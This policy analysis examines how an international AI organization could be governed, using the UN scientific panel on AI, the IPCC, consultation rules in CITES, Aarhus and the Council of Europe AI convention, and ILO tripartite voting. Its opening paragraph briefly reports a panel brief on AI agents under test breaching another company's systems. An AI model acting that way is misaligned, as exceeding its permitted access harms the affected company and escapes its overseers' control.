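At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio (who also sits on the EU AI Act's scientific panel) and Maria Ressa (a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize). They published the preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In September the panel announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined how AI agents being tested at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late November there was also a brief on how countries can build AI capacity, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

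| Element | Rule for the UN panel | Remaining opening for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Open call, then a list from the Secretary-General | UN officials decide who reaches the list |
| Appointment | General Assembly | States can reject the list |
| Capacity | Personal, with a promise to take no instructions | Members keep their outside jobs |
| Tenure | Three years, ending for everyone on 11 February 2029 | No rule on reappointment |
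| Budget | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | Donors can stop giving |
| Agenda | The panel chooses subjects within a scope set by states | States can propose new tasks |
| Final text | The panel decides | No formal role for governments |

The position is also unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Members therefore don't depend on a UN salary, but somebody else supports them while they attend dozens of meetings. This probably favours people whose employers are willing to lend them out, which a large technology company can afford more easily than a small university.

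The panel's tenure is less secure than a three-year term suggests. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, gives September 2027 as the date of that review. Governments will therefore consider the panel's future about four months after it presents its first full annual report. If the panel had findings that governments would dislike, it would have a reason to soften them in that report.

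### The charge that the panel is too political

The United States told the Assembly that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate also said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of the "nontransparent way" the panel's members had been chosen, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

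The complaint about authority is weak, because the panel cannot make rules or even recommend them. The complaint about selection has more substance. The criteria were public, but the panel's FAQ does not explain how the reviewers weighed them when they cut 2,600 applicants to 40. The American objection has had less effect because members serve in a personal capacity, so two Americans remain on a panel that their government voted against. If the seats had belonged to states, the United States might have left its seat empty.

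Ukraine's delegate argued that the panel member nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. Each panel member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, but someone whose career depends on a state-owned employer may serve that government's interests without being instructed to.

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a broader case in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give the amounts or conditions, though they added that this was not evidence of capture. They also wanted a firewall between the panel and its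 secretariat, because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policy aims.

The panel already has a partial firewall, since the three people who help with editing and drafting answer to it on content and to the United Nations University for administration. The nine rapporteurs, who come from other parts of the UN system, are not mentioned in this arrangement. Protecting the panel from the influence of its funders is harder. Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, so that no single government's donation pays for a particular report. A treaty-based AI organization could go further and fund its experts from compulsory contributions, though a council that controlled the budget could still cut their funding.

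Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter what the panel publishes. The resolution gives them no power to do this. The Assembly may hear updates from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views, but the panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The panel is better protected in this respect than most similar bodies.

Their most convincing criticism is about disagreement among the experts. The panel describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, yet the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members disputed or how many disputed them. Britain had urged the panel in February to publish its procedures for handling differences of opinion, and in July Tucker and colleagues were still asking for them. The 40 experts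 have to agree on a text, so they face pressure to compromise even with governments kept out of the drafting. Publishing signed dissents would make the disputes visible and would take little effort.

A definition can also be political. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel, in trying to be neutral, defined AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. He fears that policies based on the report will overlook them too. The objection is stronger against the definition than against the whole report, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". But legal drafters often copy definitions without the surrounding discussion, so a treaty that used this one would need separate wording on who is responsible for an AI system.

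### The charge that it is too detached

Other critics think governments have too small a role in the panel's work. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, although four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

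Oweke argues that governments may ignore findings from a body they had no part in. The negotiators also could not agree on rules of procedure, so the AI panel had to invent its own while writing its first report. By contrast, the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states, which decides how experts prepare reports and settle disputes.

Governments have more influence over the panel than this criticism implies. They can nominate candidates, approve the list, question the co-chairs and end the panel's mandate, and the panel has said it is ready to take on tasks that member states set. China asked in February for capacity-building to be a "core issue", and the panel published a brief on it within the year. The July report did not include capacity-building among its examples of future briefs, so the panel may have been responding to governments, but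 it may equally have decided on its own that the subject deserved a brief. An outsider could tell which only if the panel published its reasons for choosing subjects, which Tucker and colleagues had also requested.

The larger difficulty for a binding AI organization is that the UN panel's annual report cannot give prescriptive advice. The Stockholm Convention's committee can recommend restricting a chemical, which gives governments a proposal to vote on. The UN panel could report that models trained with a certain amount of computation have become more dangerous, but its annual report could not propose lowering the limit. An organization that relied on the panel for evidence would still need its own technical committee to draft proposals.

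### What government approval does for the climate panel

Unlike the AI panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets government representatives approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the long assessments from published research. Before that approval, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, each draft goes through three reviews, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and finally by governments.

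*The Politics of Approval*, a study of the approval procedure, explains that the summary is the IPCC's most widely circulated product and that its sentences end up in ministers' speeches and treaty negotiations. A government that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credits this political support with helping IPCC findings pass directly into national and international policy.

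One drawback of the IPCC's process is that the whole of it takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. The AI panel produced its preliminary report within four months of first meeting. This comparison favors the AI panel, because its report was short and had no comparable outside review. But even a process half as long as the IPCC's would be too slow for AI.

Approval can also affect what a report contains. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They think the risk is greatest where scientists must assign probabilities to uncertain futures, and much of the argument about advanced AI involves such estimates. A government that wants to protect its AI companies could ask for "may" in place of "is likely to" and present the change as scientific caution, without disputing any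 experimental results.

Governments can even dispute the timetable. Some want the next set of IPCC reports approved in 2028, in time for that year's international stocktake of progress on climate change. Others, including China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, have argued that developing countries need longer to review the drafts. The climate news site Carbon Brief reported in an April 2026 *Q&A* that five successive sessions had failed to set delivery dates. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly lamented that delegates at one session were debating "pronouns and footnotes" while a category five hurricane crossed the Caribbean.

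The request for more time is reasonable for a ministry with three climate specialists and thousands of pages to check. It also suits governments that do not want the reports available during the stocktake, and a former IPCC author told Carbon Brief that the purpose was to keep them out of it. A consensus procedure provides no way to tell the two motives apart. AI treaty drafters could avoid the problem by fixing publication dates in advance and paying for technical staff to help smaller delegations.

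Governments fight over single words in IPCC reports, even though the reports have no binding force, because other negotiators will quote those words. The AI panel has been free to write what it likes partly because nothing yet depends on its findings. If a treaty based binding limits on its reports, some governments would probably demand a right of approval, and the freedom that seemed easy to grant in 2025 would be much harder to defend.

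### The Oxford and Carnegie designs

Before the UN made its choice, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, proposed a two-tier compromise that would have given governments a say without letting any one of them block a sentence in the annual report. The upper tier was an Advisory Council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. Below it, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government would draft the report, with help from four working groups. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties, who could contribute to the research but not to the final drafting.

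The committee's text would be the default. A state that disagreed could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states. Any 14 states could therefore protect a sentence that the other 26 wanted to delete. The footnote is a good idea because it lets a government record its objection without changing the experts' words.

However, the final report would also need two-thirds approval if the council could not reach consensus. The same 14 states could then block the whole report until the experts changed the disputed sentence. The council would also approve the experts, for two-year renewable terms, so members hoping to stay would have a reason to please the governments that decided on their renewal. The first problem could be fixed by publishing the report on a set date with or without approval, and the second by having the experts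 serve a single longer term.

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, written with governments much as the IPCC's reports are. A separate body would publish at least one report a year on the risks of advanced AI, with independent scientists in full editorial control. They suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) or the International Science Council could host it. The two reports would inform each other, but neither would have to wait for the other.

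The UN's choice resembles the second Carnegie report in who controls the text, and the first in its breadth and host. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this combination because they thought a scientist-led process under the UN might give too little space to AI risks and still fail to win the acceptance that comes from involving governments. The warning about risks has not come true so far. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk, and the first thematic brief was about loss of control. It is harder to judge whether governments will accept the findings, because they have not yet had to act on any.

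The panel took little from Oxford's upper tier except the number 40, since its members are individuals and no council of states sits above them. It probably most resembles UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply data to UNSCEAR and review its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids questions about the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

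Britain commissioned another international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, in 2023, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Scientists control both assessments, which share a chair, Bengio. Governments have not approved any global AI report sentence by sentence. If a binding organization needs governments to commit to a set of facts, its council could vote on a short statement of which findings it accepts and leave the experts' report unchanged.

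### When composition becomes a legal question

A dispute over whether a panel is balanced has no legally correct answer unless a treaty sets a definite test for membership. The founding convention of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization set one for its Maritime Safety Committee. The organization's Assembly elected the committee's 14 members from states with an important interest in maritime safety, and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

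The Assembly held the first election on 15 January 1959. Liberia was third and Panama eighth on its list of members by registered tonnage, but the Assembly elected neither. Foreigners owned many of the ships that flew their flags, and opponents doubted that such countries had a real interest in safety at sea. Liberia proposed asking the ICJ whether the committee was lawful.

In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the ICJ advised that the committee had not been properly constituted. The Assembly had argued in effect that a power to elect includes a power to choose. The judges replied that registered tonnage was the objective test for the eight places reserved for the largest ship-owning nations, and that the guarantee would be meaningless if the Assembly could fill those places freely. Two dissenting judges thought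 that a vote with a predetermined result was not an election. One of them, Lucio Moreno Quintana, also considered ownership a better measure than registration and wanted a genuine link between a ship's owner and its flag.

The committee's members were states, so the opinion does not directly govern a panel of individuals. The rule also did not make the committee independent, because it guaranteed a majority to the countries with the most shipping to regulate. The ICJ enforced that guarantee. If an AI treaty includes membership rules, a court may protect a privileged group's seats as firmly as it would protect a ban on conflicts of interest.

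The argument over flags could easily recur. Suppose a treaty reserves five committee seats for the states with the most AI computing power. If an American company runs a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates, one government will count the chips by location and another by ownership, and the choice of method could decide who gets the fifth seat. The treaty would have to specify how to count computing power, which source of figures to use and the date they apply to.

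Vague membership criteria are harder to enforce than precise ones. A third American on the UN panel would plainly have broken resolution 79/325, but it would be hard to prove that a member lacked "outstanding expertise". Where a committee's recommendations have legal force, a company facing restrictions will look for any membership rule that the organization has broken. The treaty should name the body that decides challenges to a committee's membership, set a short deadline for bringing them, and state whether the committee's earlier recommendations stand if a challenge succeeds.

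## Who is consulted, and what the organization owes them

Seats on expert committees go to people with recognized knowledge of a subject. A nurse whose hospital uses AI to rank patients will rarely get one, although she may know better than the committee where the system fails. An international organization can learn from her through consultation. But consultation can mean anything from a web form to months of hearings, so a treaty that requires it without specifying its form commits the organization to very little.

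### Six duties that consultation can include

| Duty | What the organization must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the subject and date early | Only groups with staff near the headquarters hear in time |
| Access to documents | Publish the draft and the evidence for it | People comment on a text that has already changed |
| Right to speak | Give outsiders the floor before the decision | Observers sit through the meeting in silence |
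| Right to submit evidence | Accept written material and pass it to the decision-makers | Only people who can travel take part |
| Reasoned reply | Explain which points it accepted or rejected | Nobody can tell whether anyone read the comments |
| Right to complain | Let people challenge a breach of the other duties | The organ can skip a step at no cost |

An organization can admit observers and still neglect all six duties to them. Suppose a council invites a federation of patients' groups to observe its vote on testing rules for medical AI. The invitation arrives a week before the meeting, and only governments receive the draft. The chair calls on states until time runs out, so the federation never speaks, and the delegates settle the wording in a smaller meeting without it. The federation gets no reply to the paper it submitted and has nowhere to complain, but the official record still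 lists it as a participant.

### Wildlife trade: a right to attend

CITES, the 1973 convention on international trade in endangered species, makes it hard for governments to keep observers out. Under Article XI, a non-governmental body that is "technically qualified" in wildlife protection or management may attend the conference unless at least one-third of the parties present object. If 150 of the 185 parties attended, 50 would have to object. WAICO, by contrast, allows only non-member states and intergovernmental organizations to become observers.

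A national group also needs the approval of the state where it is based, so a government can keep out a domestic critic without asking any other party. International groups need no such approval, and a rejected national group may be able to attend as part of an international one.

Observers have the right "to participate but not to vote". The article doesn't entitle them to a reply or give them a way to complain. Some are influential anyway, because governments find their work useful. The conservation bodies IUCN and TRAFFIC, for example, publish an analysis of the proposals before each conference, which helps delegations with few biologists.

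States still make the decisions. Only a party can propose that the conference restrict trade in a species, and two-thirds of the parties present and voting must approve the proposal. A party that loses the vote can avoid the new restriction by entering a reservation within 90 days. If enough parties support a request for a secret ballot, observers in the hall cannot find out how their own country voted.

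An AI organization that copied the CITES rule would have trouble with its requirement that groups be "technically qualified". A trade association of AI developers would easily qualify, while a union of call-centre workers might not, although its members could describe what AI does to their jobs. The drafters would need to let groups qualify through their experience of AI systems as well as through technical skill.

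### Environmental decisions: a right to complain

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, whose parties are mostly European, comes close to requiring all six duties, but it places them on national authorities. Under Article 6, an authority deciding on a project such as a power plant must inform the affected public early and let them see the relevant documents. It must accept comments in writing or at a hearing, take "due account" of the result, and publish its decision with reasons. Article 9 lets people challenge the decision in court. The parties accepted much less for international organizations, where Article 3 requires them only to promote the convention's principles.

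Members of the public can complain to the convention's Compliance Committee that a state has broken its obligations. The committee's nine members serve in a personal capacity. Governments and environmental groups may nominate candidates, but only the Meeting of the Parties elects them. The Meeting also decides whether to endorse the committee's findings and whether to go beyond advice, for example by issuing a formal caution.

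ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, used this procedure in 2008 to complain that the EU's courts were almost closed to organizations like itself. The committee found against the EU, most fully in March 2017. At the Meeting of the Parties that September, the EU would not agree to endorse the findings, and the parties postponed the decision for four years. In the meantime, the EU changed its law to let environmental groups request a review of many more decisions. The Meeting endorsed the findings in October 2021, nearly 13 years after the complaint.

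A group with no vote thus helped change the law of one of the convention's most powerful parties. States kept control throughout and showed that they could delay a finding they disliked. If an AI organization took 13 years to settle a complaint about a skipped consultation, the model would have gone out of use long before the decision. The complaints body would need a short deadline and the power to ask the council to reopen the consultation while the rule was still new.

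### Food security: outsiders who organize themselves

Since a reform in 2009, the Committee on World Food Security, a UN body in Rome, has let civil society groups, companies and research bodies speak at its meetings, help prepare documents and agendas, and submit formal proposals. Only member states can vote, take decisions and draft the final report of each session.

The reform also invited civil society to set up its own mechanism for taking part, separate from the one for companies. The participating organizations decide who speaks for groups such as small farmers, fishers, Indigenous peoples and farm workers, so a government cannot choose a friendly farmers' union to represent them all. The spokespeople may still be unrepresentative, since organizers and people who speak English well have an advantage in any such network. But a farmer who feels misrepresented can at least argue with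 other farmers about it rather than having to persuade a ministry.

Civil society groups took part in negotiating the committee's 2012 guidelines on rights to land, fisheries and forests. In 2021 the civil society mechanism refused to endorse another set of guidelines, on food systems and nutrition, but states adopted them anyway. The refusal had no legal effect, although it prevented governments from presenting the text as having everyone's support.

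Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, which probably explains some of this openness. A government risks little by letting fishers propose wording that it can later ignore. In a binding AI organization, each accepted phrase could create a duty, so governments would control the drafting more closely, as they did in Strasbourg.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention withdrew access that outsiders already had. For two years, civil society observers attended every meeting of the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which then negotiated the text, set up a separate drafting group. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*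 explains that observers could still attend the committee's plenary sessions, but only potential signatories could join the drafting group.

The reason given for the change was that it would let countries speak candidly. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, had asked for it "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relays that report, which also cites anonymous sources who said the committee never formally took the decision. They said the secretariat, under American pressure and hoping for an American signature, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had adopted it.

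The official record contradicts this. In its January 2023 list of decisions, the Council of Europe (2023) noted some observers' concerns about "the decision taken by the Committee" at its previous plenary to establish the group. But the sources complained that the secretariat had recorded a decision nobody took, so the secretariat's own documents cannot settle the matter.

The Verfassungsblog article argued that closed drafting broke the committee's terms of reference and contradicted the Council of Europe's own call for democratic governance of AI. In July 2023 civil society groups wrote to the committee's chair that they deeply regretted their exclusion from the drafting group, and added that it also left out some Council of Europe participants. ECNL, a non-profit in The Hague that works on the law affecting civil society, records the letter in *Council of Europe must not water down their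 human rights standards* (2023).

Outsiders kept some of the six rights. The first draft became public, and companies and civil society groups had submitted written comments on it alongside governments. The committee's chair and bureau also held a meeting on 4 October 2023 for delegations outside the drafting group, according to a later Council of Europe record. But outsiders could no longer hear governments' arguments and answer them. Someone comparing two drafts could see that a clause had changed, but not which government had wanted the change or why.

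This mattered most for the treaty's coverage of private companies. The first draft applied only to AI systems used by the public sector. Statewatch found that several delegations wanted to include companies, but Britain's comments did not ask for this. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2024), fully covers public authorities and the companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The closed group went further than the first draft but stopped short of full coverage, and outsiders could not follow how it reached that result.

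Article 19 requires each party to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and multistakeholder consultation, "as appropriate". Those qualifications give governments wide discretion. Article 23 calls for the Conference of the Parties, where member governments will meet, to cooperate with stakeholders, including through public hearings where appropriate. Neither article requires a reasoned reply, and members of the public cannot bring complaints to the conference as they can under the Aarhus Convention.

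Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the same number on 23 October 2026, along with one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Magliveras's remark that no state had ratified the convention was still correct then, since the EU is not a state. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so it was four short on that date.

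### What rights groups wanted from the UN

Before the UN set up its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it invited written contributions. ECNL sent one with Global Partners Digital, a British organization that works on human rights and technology. The table compares some of the requests in ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* with what the General Assembly adopted in resolution 79/325.

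| Request | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| A panel of 50 to 100 members | 40 members |
| A nomination committee drawn from each stakeholder group | The Secretary-General recommends the members |
| Publication of members' declarations of interests | Members must disclose conflicts, but the resolution does not require publication |
| An advisory council, including civil society, to help set the Dialogue's agenda | Two co-chairs, one each from a developing and a developed country, choose the main topics |
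| Human rights law as the basis of the Dialogue | Human rights as one of seven listed subjects |

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported in June that the second revision of the draft resolution had reduced stakeholders' role in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment. China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, meanwhile stressed the primacy of states. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August instead describes the plenary itself as "multi-stakeholder", with a segment for governments inside it. It also encourages donors to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries, and asks that their contributions be made public.

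### The Global Dialogue in July 2026

More than 3,000 people took part in the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Non-governmental groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as an individual.

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out a programme that gave governments three and a half hours of plenary time for their statements and other stakeholders one hour on the same theme. A joint session for both groups lasted an hour and a half. The four thematic discussions ran two at a time, so an organization with one delegate could follow only two.

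The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* includes a transcript of the second afternoon. One panellist wanted rules that keep up with the technology and allow for differences between industries. Another suggested learning from two decades of internet governance and asking the communities at greatest risk to help set priorities. The panellists had a right to speak, but no government had to answer them. The moderator then thanked the panel, UN officials launched a website, and ministers resumed reading statements from the previous day's list.

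Five civil society coalitions reached a similar judgment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue as a start but found few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and thought women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part. Their requests for next time include help with visas, a way to contribute for people who cannot get a turn to speak, confirmation for speakers that they are on the list, and notice of panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

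Written evidence was easier to submit. IT-Online (2026) reported that consultations began in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. It adds that it remains unclear how far the organizers will use these suggestions. Replying would have been manageable, since reading 1,500 submissions at 20 minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three months' work for one official, who could then group the main points and answer them.

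The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September that identifies four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development if governments weigh the risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights, especially children's, and the need for international cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces all four. The coalitions had asked the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach and to name uses that call for a ban or moratorium, such as mass biometric surveillance. Neither request appears among the four areas. The co-chairs may have judged correctly that governments did not agree on them, but a reasoned reply to the coalitions would have included that explanation.

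Governments did not negotiate the summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces its political weight. It also means that no government could strike out a sentence it disliked. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General also used the meeting to announce several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI.

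The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution requires them to hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree common understandings on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. They must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but the agreement will be among governments, so outsiders will have the least access to the most politically important part of the process. Global Partners Digital had urged the UN in 2025 to avoid purely state-negotiated outcomes.

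### The case for closed negotiation

Governments have legitimate reasons for wanting some of this work to happen in private, the best of which is that it lets them speak candidly. For example, a government might be willing to let inspectors into its data centres if a rival did the same. If it said so in public, its own companies would attack the concession before the rival had offered anything in return, so it might never make the offer.

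The experience in Strasbourg gives this argument some support. The closed drafting group produced a treaty, which the United States signed on the first day. Aneja and Gupta note that the United States stayed away from the open Dialogue, which produced a summary. But the Dialogue had no mandate to draft a treaty, and the American government had changed between the two events. The United States, which had asked for the secrecy, has also not ratified the convention, so the convention does not yet bind it.

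The need for candour also justifies less secrecy than governments often claim. It is a reason to keep offers confidential while bargaining continues, but not to hide the draft, refuse outside evidence or leave the final choice unexplained. It is a poor defence of secret ballots at CITES, because the bargaining is over by the time of the vote.

The argument from speed is harder to test. The Verfassungsblog article contrasts two earlier Council of Europe treaties, the Cybercrime Convention of 2001, drafted in private, and the modernized data protection convention, drafted with civil society present. The first took about four years and the second about seven, which seems to favour closed doors. But the second also waited for the EU to finish its own data protection law. (The article attributes the secrecy of the first partly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but negotiations had begun in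 1997 and were nearly complete by then.)

The EU slowed the AI convention too. In August 2022 the European Commission told EU countries to hold back from the negotiations, and it didn't get its own mandate until November. Closing the drafting group to outsiders could not shorten this delay, because governments had caused it. Hearing and answering outsiders does take time, but a treaty can limit that time by setting a fixed comment period.

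Developing countries have the most reason to argue from equality among states. A small delegation may face dozens of well-funded groups, most of them from rich countries, and some may speak for companies that their own governments already listen to. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) identifies the related difficulty that the inclusiveness which gives the UN process its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

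Closing meetings to outside groups doesn't make states equal, however. In Strasbourg, Euractiv reported, the most powerful government present asked for closed meetings and got them, although it was not a member. Small delegations may also lose help they need, such as the species analyses at CITES. An AI council could address the concern about equality more directly by limiting each outside group's speaking time, requiring groups to disclose who funds them, and paying for advisers to the smaller delegations. It could then negotiate in private over a draft it had already published, and explain before voting why it accepted or rejected the main comments.

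## Giving non-state groups a vote

Publishing drafts and answering every comment still leaves the voting to governments. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 to improve working conditions, also gives votes to employers and workers. Huang uses it as a model for part of an AI organization.

### How the ILO votes

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, each delegate votes individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. Governments nominate all four, but must agree on the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organizations. If a government sends an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer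 delegate may speak but not vote.

The Conference adopts conventions (treaties on subjects such as child labour and safety at work) by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments cast 374 votes, employers 187 and workers 187, and a convention needs 499 of the 748.

| In favour, with everyone else against | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All governments | 374 | Fails |
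| All employers and all workers | 374 | Fails |
| All governments and all workers | 561 | Passes |
| All workers and 312 government delegates | 499 | Passes |
| All employers, all workers and 125 government delegates | 499 | Passes |

Governments therefore can't adopt a convention if employers and workers all vote against it. If employers and workers all vote in favour, they still need at least a third of the government votes. A convention that every employer opposes and every worker supports can still pass, but it needs 83 percent of the government votes.

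Abstentions change these calculations because they don't count as votes cast. A vote is valid if the votes cast equal at least half the number of delegates attending. If all 748 attended and every employer and worker delegate abstained, the 374 government votes would be just enough to make the vote valid, and the governments could adopt the convention by themselves. If one government delegate also abstained, the vote would be void.

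Employers and workers have this much power over a text partly because a convention binds only the states that ratify it. Every government must put a newly adopted convention before its parliament or other competent authority, even if the government voted against it, but ratification is optional. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*, 157 of the 187 members have ratified Convention No. 87 on freedom of association, one of the ILO's most important treaties. The other 30 include the United States and Brazil. Members have less freedom to opt out of the ten "fundamental" conventions, because they are expected to respect the core principles of those conventions even without ratifying them.

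The ILO's decisions about money do bind its members directly, and its constitution requires a committee of government representatives to approve the budget and each state's share of it. The constitution also lets the Conference add technical experts to its committees, but without a vote. Delegates vote because they represent a government, employers or workers.

### Huang's council of equals

Huang's proposal on Völkerrechtsblog is for a civil society council in which affected communities, developers and states would have an equal voice. Huang describes the ILO as giving governments, employers and workers "each one vote", but votes there belong to individual delegates, and governments have twice as many as either of the other groups.

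Suppose the proposed council had 30 delegates from each group and made binding decisions by a two-thirds majority. A decision would then need 60 of the 90 votes. The developers and communities could bind the states even if all 30 state delegates voted against, because blocking a decision would take 31 votes.

Developers and communities probably wouldn't all vote together, but they wouldn't need to. With equal voices, if 25 delegates from each of those groups supported a rule, ten of the 30 states, or a third, would be enough to pass it. With the ILO's proportions, the states would have 60 votes and the other groups 30 each, so the rule would need 80 of 120. With the same 50 non-state votes, it would need another 30 from governments, which would take 15 states, or half of them.

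Huang calls the council advisory, so the proposal itself would not let anyone outvote the states. That could change if negotiators later give the council the power to make decisions, perhaps because campaigners complain that governments ignore it. Even if the council stays advisory, it isn't clear why states should fill a third of the seats on a body meant to tell them what other people think, when they would already have their own governing council.

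### The right to strike

A long dispute at the ILO shows what can happen when a group with votes rejects the findings of an expert committee. The ILO's Committee of Experts has 20 members who serve in their individual capacity. The experts examine reports from governments on how they apply conventions, along with information from unions and employers' associations. They publish "observations" on serious problems. A separate Committee on Standards, with delegates from governments, employers and workers, then chooses some of these cases to discuss at the Conference.

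Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, gives workers' and employers' organizations the right to organize their "activities" but doesn't mention strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts that the experts thought in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 had concluded that it protected a right to strike. Employers' representatives had been objecting since 1989, both to this reading and to the experts' authority to interpret the convention at all.

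In 2012 this objection led the employers to refuse to discuss cases that involved Convention No. 87 or a right to strike, and they and the workers couldn't agree on a list of cases. As a result, the Committee on Standards examined no cases of non-compliance at all that year. It has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions. In 2013 the employers also asked for a note in the experts' reports saying that the experts' views were neither legally authoritative nor binding.

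The employers had a reasonable legal argument. The ILO's constitution sends disputes over the interpretation of conventions to the ICJ, and the experts' terms of reference did not mention interpretation. But a committee can hardly judge whether a country is applying a treaty without interpreting it. The experts had also developed their reading over decades, and most governments that were parties to the convention had accepted it.

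After negotiations failed, the workers' group asked in July 2023 for the dispute to go to the ICJ. The decision belonged to the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, which has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. If all 56 voted and the employers were opposed, the workers would need the support of at least 15 governments to reach a simple majority of 29. The Governing Body agreed that November to ask the court whether the convention protects the right to strike. The workers had originally proposed also asking whether the experts were competent to derive the right from the convention and to specify its limits, but the adopted text did not include that question.

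On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges reasoned that strikes are one of the main ways workers' organizations defend their members, and that nothing in the convention excludes them. They gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the experts, but stressed that they were not obliged to follow those views. They did not decide the right's exact content, scope or conditions for use.

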